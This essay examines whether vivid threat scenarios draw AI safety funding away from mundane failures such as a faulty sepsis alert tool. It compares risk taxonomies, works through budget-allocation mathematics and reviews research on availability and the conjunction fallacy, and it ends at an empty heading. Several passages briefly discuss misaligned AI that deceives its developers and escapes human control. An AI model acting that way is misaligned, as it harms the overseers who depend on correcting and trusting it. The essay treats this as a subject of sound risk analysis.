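# Vivid threat scenarios and the allocation of AI safety research

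## What is the claim, and what would make it true?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. For example, researchers test whether a chatbot will explain how to make a weapon, or whether a medical tool gives sound advice. Companies, governments and charities fund this work from limited budgets. Some critics think these funders divide their budgets badly, because the dangers that make the most gripping stories attract more money than they deserve.

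Suppose a small group that wants to kill many people asks an AI model to help make a biological weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, notes that AI systems can supply expert-level laboratory instructions and details about pathogens. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Experts still find it hard to judge how much the difficulty of obtaining and handling the materials hinders attackers.

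Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No one independent had evaluated it at the time. When researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) explains that the hospitals had not noticed because clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge a model's accuracy across a population. These figures don't measure deaths, and doctors may well have recognised sepsis in many of the patients the model missed.

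The critics claim that vivid scenarios, especially those with a malicious user, draw AI safety money and effort away from mundane failures that do more expected harm. A vivid scenario is a concrete, detailed and emotionally striking story of how harm could happen, like the bioweapon plot. A mundane failure, like the sepsis model's, is an undramatic case of a system not doing what its makers and users wanted.

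Expected harm is the probability of each possible outcome times its damage, added up. Suppose an attack with an engineered germ has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a given year and would kill 100,000 people. Its expected harm is 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that a faulty hospital tool has a 90% chance of causing 200 deaths that year and a 10% chance of causing 50. Its expected harm is 180 plus 5, or 185 deaths. On these invented numbers, the hospital tool is the worse danger. But if the chance of the attack is 1 in 500, its expected harm is 200 deaths, and the attack is worse. Nobody can measure the chance of such an attack that precisely, so people can accept the same definition and still rank the two dangers differently. Even if they agreed on the ranking, the right way to divide a budget would also depend on how much harm the next dollar spent on each danger could prevent.

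### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 most people who wrote about AI risk divided it into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described this division and argued that it left a good deal out. Misuse means using AI unethically, most clearly with malice, such as spreading fake videos to disrupt politics. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. They added structural risk, which is harm that comes from how AI changes incentives and competition. It can occur even if nobody misuses the technology and every system works as designed.

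Zwetsloot and Dafoe use an example from outside AI, the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped to bring on a war that few governments wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest asking how much of the danger would remain if one person behaved differently. If disarming one criminal or training one engineer would remove most of it, misuse or accident describes it well. If the danger would stay about the same, its cause is structural. They write that it may be more useful to ask why an avalanche's slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

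A single event can belong under more than one of these headings. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators first blamed the car's vision software. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that later investigations showed the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had deliberately switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident, since nobody wanted a death, but better vision software would not have prevented it, and a different engineer in the same job would have faced the same pressure. For this reason *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher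 Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any danger, which means it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) asked people to stop using the older division without caveats. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival.) He argued that calling a disaster an "accident" excuses the people who built and released the system, because it suggests that nobody could have seen it coming. "Misuse" suggests a villain who set out to destroy the world, and almost nobody wants that. He expects the danger to come instead from people who are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He thinks most of the existential risk from AI is structural in this way, and compares it to climate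 change.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that calling a commercial product's failure an "accident" tends to assign blame. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To him, "structural" by contrast suggests that no particular company was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point but worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers simply need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful. In a comment on the *Clarifications* post, he also recommended a finer scale from law, which runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident. The Uber engineers would probably fall somewhere in the middle.

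This disagreement is partly about the connotations of the word "accident", which can still be used narrowly to mean harm that nobody intended, whoever is to blame. Krueger's objection is a bigger problem for any tally that classifies every research project as addressing either misuse or accidents. A project on how competition leads firms to cut corners fits neither category well, and a comparison of funding for the two could leave it out.

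### Misalignment as a vivid accident

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. The harm it does is an accident in the narrow sense of the word. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an introductory page on the forum LessWrong, classes misalignment as an accident, along with city fires and reactor meltdowns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a category called malfunctions, which includes both unreliable output, such as misleading advice, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Yet a story about an AI system that deceives its developers and escapes their control is as dramatic as one about any terrorist plot.

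Other classifications separate misalignment from accidents. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from very capable AI, distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. In misalignment, the system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, though they use "knowingly" in a very broad sense. They sum up what drives misuse as "The user is an adversary" and what drives misalignment as "The AI is an adversary". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* also treats accidents and misalignment as separate risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*,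 group accidents with misuse and treat misaligned goals separately. A figure for spending on "accident research" could therefore include nearly all work on misalignment or none of it, depending on the classification used.

It is clearer to ask two separate questions about each danger: whether a person meant harm, and whether the danger makes a striking story.

| | Vivid | Undramatic |
|---|---|---|
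| **Malicious user** | A group uses AI to help make a biological weapon | Criminals use AI to write scam messages |
| **No malicious user** | A misaligned system escapes human control | A hospital tool misses most sepsis cases |

The line between the columns is blurred because vividness depends partly on how the story is told. A scam becomes vivid once the story includes a named pensioner and a fake recording of her grandson's voice. Structural risks mostly belong in the lower row, but they can fall in either column. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe one dramatic risk, that AI could help states track each other's nuclear missiles and so tempt them to strike first in a crisis. They also mention the undramatic risk of markets drifting towards monopoly.

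"Vivid versus mundane" and "misuse versus accident" are therefore different comparisons, and a budget can be balanced on one but not the other. Suppose a fund spends $4 million on AI-assisted bioweapons, $1 million on scams, $4 million on loss of control and $1 million on faulty medical advice. Misuse and accidents receive $5 million each, which looks balanced, but vivid dangers receive $8 million and mundane ones $2 million. Moving all the bioweapons money to loss of control would cut misuse funding to $1 million and raise accident funding to $9 million, without changing the split between vivid and mundane dangers.

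Real critics differ in the same way. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that the story of a rogue superintelligence distracts from problems such as mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Its vivid scenario is an accident and much of what it displaces is misuse, which is nearly the opposite of the complaint about terrorists and hackers. Chalkidis and Søgaard's *Brainrot* (2026) comes closer to that complaint. It argues that AI safety work has covered malicious actors, harmful content, discrimination and false information but overlooked addiction to AI systems and deskilling, the loss of abilities through relying on AI.

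Malice and vividness may also affect people differently. In the discussion under Krueger's post, Steven Byrnes agreed that accident versus misuse is a poor way to divide existential risk from AI, but he wanted to keep the distinction between disasters that an AI's makers intended and those they did not. He wrote that newcomers sometimes assume any talk of an AI catastrophe must be about someone causing it on purpose. Deliberate destruction seems possible to them, while an AI acting against its owners' wishes seems like science fiction. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, a story about misalignment can be as vivid as one about terrorists and still persuade fewer people, so evidence about one kind of story will not automatically apply to the other.

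### Four links

The claim is a causal one, and it needs four things to be true:

1. Vividness or malice raises people's estimate of a danger above what the evidence supports.
2. The raised estimate reaches the people who allocate money and research time, and changes what they do.
3. Other work loses money, staff or attention as a result.
4. The lost work would have prevented more harm than the work that took its place.

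The claim fails if any one of these links fails. If each link has a 70% chance of holding, and the chances are independent, the chance that all of them hold is about 24%. The links can also hold for one funder but not another, or hold so weakly that the total effect is small.

A lopsided allocation of research does not show that vivid stories caused it. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the pattern they describe: legal requirements, companies' commercial interests, the tangibility of a threat, the appeal of problems on which progress is easy, and industry's influence over academic research. Only tangibility resembles vividness, and only loosely, because they mainly mean that a toxic sentence or an illegal image is easy to identify, whereas a slow loss of critical thinking is not. They add that the list relies heavily on their own perception. Their count of papers at leading AI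 conferences is also some evidence against the idea that threats from malicious actors dominate research, since these came third, well behind false information and discrimination.

People who allocate research effort may also have reasons unrelated to how vivid a scenario is. Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, and because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can reduce it further. That judgment could be wrong, but it is an argument about probability. Critics could object that it considers only incidents large enough to significantly harm humanity, and so excludes thousands of smaller failures without considering their combined harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects to a similar restriction across the whole field, arguing that if AI safety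 means preventing catastrophe, research on present or lesser harms automatically gets low priority. A critic might answer that vivid stories led researchers to choose the narrow definition, which is possible but would need separate evidence.

Critics often take for granted that a focus on extinction scenarios takes resources from other work. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin advocacy group, argued in a 2025 position paper that resource allocation reflects the priority given to these scenarios, and pointed to grants that OpenAI has offered since 2023 for research on the safety of superhuman AI. But the grants do not show that anyone would otherwise have spent the money on present harms. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* makes a conditional claim, which seems right, that a focus on extinction becomes counterproductive when it crowds out other research, meaning that attention or money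 for one problem reduces what another receives. Its opponents reply that extinction scenarios attract researchers and funding. If these would not have come for anything else, work on ordinary problems loses nothing.

Swoboda and colleagues examined a related claim, that talk of existential risk distracts from the harms of current AI, and found the same gap. One step in the argument is that such talk increases hype and investment. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry. They also note that even if such talk had increased investment, the money could fund work on both current and future problems. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, but the argument has this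 gap regardless of who identifies it.

If research on mundane failures does lose funding, the harm depends on who else would do the work. A company whose product fails its own customers usually has a reason to fix it, and hospitals, insurers and regulators have reasons to check medical software, so the loss of a safety grant might matter little. But these incentives are not always enough. The sepsis model's customers were hospitals full of trained staff, and they kept using it because they could not see how often it was wrong.

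## How should research effort be divided between dangers?

A critic who calls spending distorted needs a standard for how it should be divided. Two possible standards are to spend the same amount on every danger or to spend in proportion to each danger's expected harm. Both can waste money because neither accounts for how much harm research can prevent.

Research on a danger usually brings diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers advice charity, gives the usual explanation: people take the best opportunities first, so later money achieves less. A simple formula has this property. Suppose a danger would do harm H each year if nobody researched it, and that spending x million dollars on research cuts the harm to

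H · exp(−x/k)

Here exp(−x/k) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x/k. The constant k measures how hard the danger is to reduce, since every k million dollars removes about 63% of the remaining harm. If H and k are both 100, the first $100 million reduces the harm to 37 and the second reduces it to 14. At any point, the next million dollars prevents about (H/k) · exp(−x/k) of harm, which is the remaining harm divided by k.

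A funder with a fixed budget should divide it between dangers so that the next million would prevent the same amount of harm wherever it was spent. If the next million would prevent 2 units of harm when spent on one danger and 1 unit when spent on another, the funder gains by moving a million from the second to the first. Each move makes further spending on the first danger a little less valuable and further spending on the second a little more valuable, until moving money no longer helps. A danger should get nothing if even its first million would prevent less harm than the next million spent elsewhere.

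In symbols, the funder wants the smallest possible sum of H_i · exp(−x_i/k_i), where the amounts x_i add up to the budget. The method of Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for problems with a fixed total, gives this condition for every danger that receives money:

(H_i/k_i) · exp(−x_i/k_i) = λ

Solving for the spending gives x_i = k_i · ln(H_i/(k_i · λ)), where λ is the harm that the next million would prevent. The funder chooses λ so that the amounts add up to the budget.

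### A worked split

Suppose that without research, misuse would do 100 units of harm a year and accidents would do 300. Both have a k of 100, and the budget is $200 million. The rule requires the remaining harm from each to be equal, so spending on accidents must exceed spending on misuse by 100 · ln(3), or about $110 million. Misuse therefore gets about $45 million and accidents get about $155 million. Each danger then does about 64 units of harm a year, and the total is about 127.

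A funder who overrates misuse sixfold believes it would do 600 units of harm. The funder applies the rule correctly to this mistaken estimate and spends $135 million on misuse and $65 million on accidents. The true remaining harm is 26 units from misuse and 156 from accidents. The total of 182 is 43% more than necessary, though smaller errors do much less damage.

| How far the funder overrates misuse | Misuse ($m) | Accidents ($m) | Remaining harm | Excess over the best split |
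|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 45 | 155 | 127 | none |
| Twofold | 80 | 120 | 135 | 6% |
| Threefold | 100 | 100 | 147 | 15% |
| Sixfold | 135 | 65 | 182 | 43% |

Near the best split, an extra million dollars does almost as much good on one danger as on the other, so putting some of it in the wrong place does little harm. If a critic shows that vivid stories make funders overrate a danger by half, the bias is real, but it would have to be much larger to do much harm.

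At the best split, the next million dollars of research would prevent 0.64 units of harm whether it went to accidents or misuse, so there is no reason to move money between them. The average harm prevented per million dollars is higher for accidents (1.5 units) than for misuse (0.8), but these averages can mislead because they include the first, most productive millions. Engineers who plan flood defences and similar protection face the same problem. Špačková and Straub (2015), in *Cost-benefit analysis for optimization of risk protection under budget constraints*, show that planners who define the ratio of benefits to costs inconsistently can end up choosing worse measures.

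### When the larger danger should wait

Suppose that accidents are harder to prevent, with a k of 400 instead of 100. The first $1 million spent on misuse still prevents about 1 unit of harm (100/100), but the first $1 million spent on accidents prevents only 0.75 (300/400). The first $29 million should therefore all go to misuse, even though accidents do three times the harm. Misuse should get more than half of any budget below about $77 million. With the full $200 million, the best split is $63 million for misuse and $137 million for accidents.

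The mathematics comes from the search for submarines. Bernard Koopman, who wrote up his studies for the US Navy in 1946, asked how to divide a search between two areas when the target could be in either. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) derives Koopman's answer, which uses the same exponential curve. Suppose a submarine is three times as likely to be in the eastern area as in the western one, but the eastern area is four times as large. The searchers should begin in the west, where each hour covers a larger share of the area, and add the east only after a certain amount of searching has failed. Koopman also found that searchers who receive extra hours later end up with the same division as if they had known the total from the start. A research funder whose budget grows could likewise put each new dollar where it does the most good.

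Stubbornness also changes how much harm bias causes. If accidents have a k of 400, the funder who overrates misuse sixfold spends the entire $200 million on misuse. The remaining harm is then 314, which is 18% above the best possible 266. That excess is smaller than the 43% from the earlier mistake, even though accident research now gets nothing, because the missing research would have achieved less.

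Real budgets for saving lives show how important it can be to distinguish a big problem from a good use of money. The Harvard Life-Saving Study, a 1990s project that one of its researchers described for the NCPA, an American think tank, examined 185 measures that together cost $21.4 billion a year and saved 592,000 years of life. Spending the same money on the measures with the lowest cost per year of life could have saved 1,230,000 years. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions at phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million.

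The researchers also calculated how many years of life could be saved by redistributing the $210 million that Americans were spending on ten of the measures. Funding the measures that saved the most years in total first would save 8,357 years, compared with 9,325 if those with the lowest cost per year of life saved were funded first. The study counted only survival, not injuries or illness. It also dealt with measures whose effects somebody had already estimated, which is rarely true of AI safety research.

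Medical research funding seems to be similarly wasteful. Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, compared the research budgets of the US National Institutes of Health with five measures of how much harm each disease does. In 2019, differences in harm accounted for 1% to 5% of the variation in funding across 26 conditions. They concluded that the allocation was inefficient and should follow disease burden more closely.

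That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlation alone. The burden of a disease today is the harm that remains after decades of research and treatment. In the first worked example, the best split gives accidents more than three times as much money as misuse and leaves exactly the same amount of harm from each. Someone who compared spending with remaining harm would find no relationship, even though the budget was divided perfectly. When dangers differ in k, the best split leaves the most harm from the ones that are hardest to reduce. Carter and Gevorkian cite an earlier finding that is better evidence of waste. Funding for most diseases in 2019 was close to its level ten years before, regardless of how their burden had changed.

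### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Few funders know H or k, so many use a rougher test. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell, which evaluates charities. The test breaks the value of the next dollar into three factors, which 80,000 Hours later defined numerically:

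- Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem.
- Tractability is the share of the problem solved by a given percentage increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one more dollar brings, which is large when few people work on the problem.

Multiplied together, the shares and percentages cancel and leave the good done per extra dollar. The split chosen by the funder who overrated misuse sixfold, with both k's at 100, works out like this:

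| | Misuse | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | $135m | $65m |
| Importance: harm remaining | 26 | 156 |
| Tractability: share of it removed by 1% more money | 1.35% | 0.65% |
| Neglectedness: budget increase from $1m more | 0.74% | 1.53% |
| Harm prevented by the next $1m | 0.26 | 1.56 |

The next million would do six times as much good on accidents, which is exactly the factor by which the funder overrated misuse.

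No single factor can determine how to divide research effort. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, which causes almost two-thirds of ill health worldwide. Few institutes work on its causes, but many scientists neglect it because they think it is very hard to solve. Low spending is a reason to prioritise a problem only when others have neglected it for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours also warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so malaria looks more pressing than global health. Vivid scenarios are narrow almost by definition, so comparing one type of bioweapon plot with all accidents would favour the plot even before anyone had estimated how likely either was.

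Owen Cotton-Barratt derived a similar formula in a different way, in a series of essays for the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research group at Oxford. He considered a problem of unknown difficulty, where a solution might take twice, ten times or a thousand times as much work as people have done so far. Each doubling of the total work then adds roughly the same chance of success. The value of another dollar is therefore the benefit of a solution, times a measure of tractability, divided by the money already spent.

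In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that each doubling of a field's resources does about the same amount of good if the field contains many problems whose difficulty varies widely and has little to do with their benefits. On this view, equally tractable dangers should receive money in proportion to their harm. Misuse would get $50 million and accidents $150 million, close to the $45 million and $155 million from the exponential formula. With the sixfold error, misuse would get $133 million and accidents $67 million, again close to the formula's result.

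The two curves differ at the start of a field. Under the exponential formula, a danger that is hard to make progress on may warrant no funding, whereas under logarithmic returns the first dollar spent on any danger is enormously valuable. Cotton-Barratt warns that his logarithmic approximation can fail at the beginning or end of a field, and much AI safety research is near the beginning.

He also thinks tractability may matter less than the other two factors. In his nuclear fusion example, he assumes a 50% chance of success by the time people have spent 100 times the resources invested so far, and gets a benefit of $22 for each extra dollar. Raising the 100 to 10,000 would only halve that benefit. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, a forum post, similarly estimates that tractability varies by a factor of 100 to 1,000 between the problems people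 choose to analyse, far less than importance or neglectedness. But when two dangers are close in size, even a modest difference in tractability can decide which should get the next dollar. A fourfold difference was enough to send the first $29 million to the smaller danger.

### The arithmetic of rare disasters

So far H has been a known number, but for some dangers it is an average over many years in which nothing happens and a few in which a great many people die. A disaster with a 0.1% chance each year of killing a million people has an expected harm of 1,000 deaths a year, yet there is about a 90% chance (0.999^100) that a century passes without it.

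A disaster with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. A faulty product that kills 900 people every year has lower expected harm, but in about nine centuries out of ten it would kill 90,000 people while the disaster killed nobody. The historical record would be misleading in the tenth century too, because a single disaster would bring that century's average to 10,000 deaths a year, ten times the expected figure.

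Experience also corrects mistaken estimates slowly. Suppose one funder puts the yearly chance at 0.1% and another puts it at 0.6%, the same sixfold error as before. The first would expect a 90% chance of an uneventful century, and the second 55%. A hundred uneventful years would therefore favour the first estimate only slightly, and funders have to set budgets much sooner than that. Measuring the benefit of research is just as hard. A project that halved the chance from 0.1% to 0.05% would save 500 lives a year on average, but its effect would probably not be observable for decades.

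Harm of this kind, in which a few very large events account for much of the total, is called heavy-tailed. Pandemics are a familiar example. *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023) uses simulations to estimate that respiratory pandemics will kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, though most years will have far fewer deaths. It puts the chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, so thirty years could easily pass without one. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a forum post that fits statistical curves to past epidemics, attributes 94% of expected deaths to epidemics that kill at least 0.1% of humanity in a year.

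A funder who ranked diseases by last year's deaths would miss most of the danger from pandemics, and a funder who ranked AI dangers by recorded incidents could make the same mistake. But pandemics have happened often enough for researchers to estimate their probability from past outbreaks. The probability of a catastrophe that AI has never caused has to be estimated from argument and judgment, so a gripping story can raise the estimate more easily.

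### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that research on one danger affects only the harm from that danger, but attackers may change targets in response to defences. It also assumes that k is known, but funders learn how hard a problem is by trying to solve it, and the results are often ambiguous. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a researcher who cannot tell whether a failure means that the idea was bad or the problem is hard.

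Uncertainty about k can raise the value of the first dollars spent on a danger. Suppose k for accidents is equally likely to be 100 or 700. The average is 400, as in the example where misuse came first. But the first million dollars spent on accidents would prevent either 3 units of harm or 0.43, an average of 1.7, which is more than the 1 unit it would prevent if spent on misuse. The funder should therefore start with accidents, and early results might show which value is correct.

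Research may be unable to prevent some harms. The Stanford economist Charles Jones adds this possibility to the same exponential curve in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025). His baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk, only half of which spending can remove, and assumes that spending a full year of national output would remove half of that removable risk. The model still recommends spending 15.8% of output each year for a decade. If a year's output would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the figure drops to 7.2%. If it would remove four-fifths, the figure is 12.5%, also below the baseline, because more effective spending removes more of the risk sooner. When Jones drew his assumptions at random from wide ranges, the best amount to spend was zero in a third of the draws, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. He chose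 the ranges himself, but the results show how strongly the right budget depends on tractability, even when everyone agrees that the possible harm is enormous.

Research on one danger can also help with another. Carter and Gevorkian point out that drugs developed for HIV led to similar treatments for hepatitis C. In AI, a better way of monitoring what a model is doing might catch both a criminal's request and a malfunction. Suppose each dollar spent on misuse research also reduced harm from accidents as much as fifty cents spent on accident research. With both k's at 100, the split of $135 million and $65 million produced by the sixfold error would then leave 106 units of harm, only 2% more than the best possible split.

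Safety research can also have less welcome side effects, since some of it makes AI systems more capable. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models how a company should divide its computing power. He finds that committing to a fixed share for safety before knowing how well the research works has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities. In his model, extra computing power for safety is taken from serving customers or from capability research, so one kind of safety work need not grow at the expense of another. Safety knowledge acquired early also reduces every later danger, an advantage that a formula for one year's budget leaves out.

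Money is easier to move between projects than people are. A biologist who studies engineered viruses may have little to offer a team that tests medical software. 80,000 Hours estimates that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as a typical member, so moving people away from what they do best can sacrifice much of their impact. If few researchers can work on a danger, extra grants may mostly raise their salaries until new people have trained.

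Other people's spending matters as much as the funder's own. Suppose companies already spend $100 million a year on preventing accidents, to protect their products and reputations, and that this work is as good as anything the funder could pay for. In the first worked example, the best split of the combined $300 million is $95 million for misuse and $205 million for accidents. The funder should therefore put $95 million into misuse and $105 million into accidents, a nearly even split even though accidents are three times as large a danger. If the companies would cut their own spending in response to the grants, the funder should give accidents even less. Cotton-Barratt notes that grants can also lead others to spend more, since a new funder may convince them that a problem is worth their money.

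## Do vivid descriptions make a danger seem more likely?

Funders have to judge the chance of an AI catastrophe without past cases to count. Psychologists have studied judgments of this kind since the early 1970s and have found several ways that describing an event affects how likely people think it is, but they disagree about whether vividness is one of them.

### Ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, described the availability heuristic, a shortcut in which people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It often works, since people usually remember common events more easily than rare ones. But people also remember famous and dramatic things more easily, even when they are rare.

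Tversky and Kahneman played people recordings of 39 names. Some recordings had 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and on others the men were the famous ones. When asked whether they had heard more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. Other listeners wrote down as many names as they could. They recalled an average of 12.3 of the 19 famous names but only 8.4 of the 20 others.

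A better-known study from the same paper is less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Most of them (105) chose the first position for most of the letters, although the third is correct for all five. Words that start with K do come to mind more easily than words with K in third place. But Tversky and Kahneman had picked these letters because they were exceptions, and only eight consonants appear more often in third place than in first. Someone who knew that most consonants appear more often in first place and applied that pattern would have got all five wrong without trying to recall any words.

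Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues (1978) gave students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, pairs of causes of death, and asked which killed more people in the United States and how many times more. Diseases killed about 15 times as many people as accidents, but the students' average estimate was 1.6 times, and only 57% of them chose disease. They also thought that tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many. Yudkowsky (2007) discusses the results in his essay *Availability*, and a reader's comment below it adds figures from the original study.

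News coverage would explain these mistakes, because tornadoes make headlines and asthma deaths rarely do. But the League members did much better. 79% of them chose disease as the deadlier cause, and their average estimate was that it kills 11.6 times as many people as accidents. Both groups were generally poor at choosing the deadlier cause only when it killed less than twice as many people as the other.

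The difference between the two groups' errors would matter a great deal when setting a budget. Suppose a funder misjudged the relative size of misuse and accidents as badly as the students misjudged disease and accidents. In the earlier worked example, where both dangers respond equally well to research, this would leave about 70% more harm than necessary. An error the size of the League members' would leave about 1% more.

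### Imagining an event

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that when an event has no past cases to remember, people judge its likelihood by trying to think of a story that leads to it, and that a single compelling story can make the event seem probable. They wrote that many readers must have felt nuclear war become more likely after watching a film in which an accident or malfunction started one. They offered this as a common experience and did not test it. Since the war in their example does not start deliberately, the effect they had in mind was not limited to misuse.

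The psychologist John Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked some people to imagine Gerald Ford winning and others to imagine Jimmy Carter winning. Each group then rated its imagined winner's chances higher than the other group did, although imagining a victory had given them no new evidence about the voters. In a second experiment, on a college football team's coming season, Carroll again found that imagining an outcome could make it seem more likely.

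Trying to imagine a danger can also make it seem less likely. Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Students who tried to imagine catching it thought they were more likely to get it if the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely if the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. People seem to use the effort of imagining something as a clue to how likely it is, so a funder who tried to imagine both a bomb plot and an unfamiliar kind of software failure could become more worried about the first and less worried about the second.

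Davies and Roy-Stang (2025), in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts*, apply these ideas to AI. They suggest that people might think AI more dangerous just after watching a film about killer robots, and less dangerous after a flattering one. Developers might plan for the harms that come to mind first and set safety goals too narrow to cover the rest. These are predictions, and the paper reports no data of its own, though it proposes ways to test some of its predictions.

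### Why detail makes a story more convincing

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more likely to come true, because every case that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI-assisted attack will kill at least 1,000 people in the next ten years. The table adds three details to this scenario, using invented figures.

| The story so far | Share of earlier cases that fit | Probability |
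|---|---|---|
| An AI-assisted attack kills at least 1,000 people | | 2% |
| The attackers use a biological weapon | 1 in 2 | 1% |
| They are former laboratory workers | 1 in 5 | 0.2% |
| They got the AI model's help by posing as vaccine researchers | 1 in 4 | 0.05% |

The last version is 40 times less likely than the first, yet many readers would find it easier to believe because its details explain how anyone could do such a thing.

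People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge a more detailed event to be more likely than a less detailed one that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated this with a description of Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer cannot be right, but 85% of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people were judging by resemblance, since Linda sounds more like a feminist than a bank teller.

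Critics have argued that many people read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried several versions of the question that discouraged this reading. When the first option said that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was active in the movement, 57% still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. It is better to show each person only one of the two options because, as *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, someone who has never seen the longer option cannot take the shorter one to exclude it.

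Tversky and Kahneman tested this in July 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland, which was then under martial law, and that the two countries would suspend relations. The forecasters also estimated the chance of a fall in American oil consumption, with or without a dramatic rise in prices. In a similar study, 245 students judged the chance of a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, with or without an earthquake in California as its cause.

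| Event | Average estimate alone | Average estimate with a cause added | Ratio | Extra harm in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | 3.4 | 19% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | 1.6 | 3% |
| Flood drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.4 | 1–2% |

The last column gives the harm if a funder overrated misuse by the same ratio but did not overrate accidents. Only the Polish scenario had an effect large enough to do much damage to a budget. Tversky and Kahneman thought the effect was smaller for oil because people who read about a fall in consumption think of higher prices anyway.

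The two groups' estimates in the Polish experiment cannot both be right, but the experiment does not show which was wrong. The story of an invasion may have made its readers overestimate the danger, or the other forecasters may have given too low a figure because they had not thought of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman considered scenarios a highly misleading way to estimate probabilities, but accepted that they can stimulate the imagination and show that something is feasible. If a detailed story about a bioweapon raises a funder's estimate, the new estimate may be more accurate than the old one.

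Tversky and Kahneman also pointed out that scenarios make an event seem more likely if it comes about through a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, than if it is equally probable but can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the plan's failure. This may be the critics' best psychological argument. An attack is a plan, and people usually describe a misaligned AI system's escape as one too. A hospital tool can fail because of bad training data, a change in its patients, a software update or staff who have learned to ignore its alarms. Each of these is unlikely on its own, so no single story shows how likely the tool is to fail.

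### Naming the causes separately

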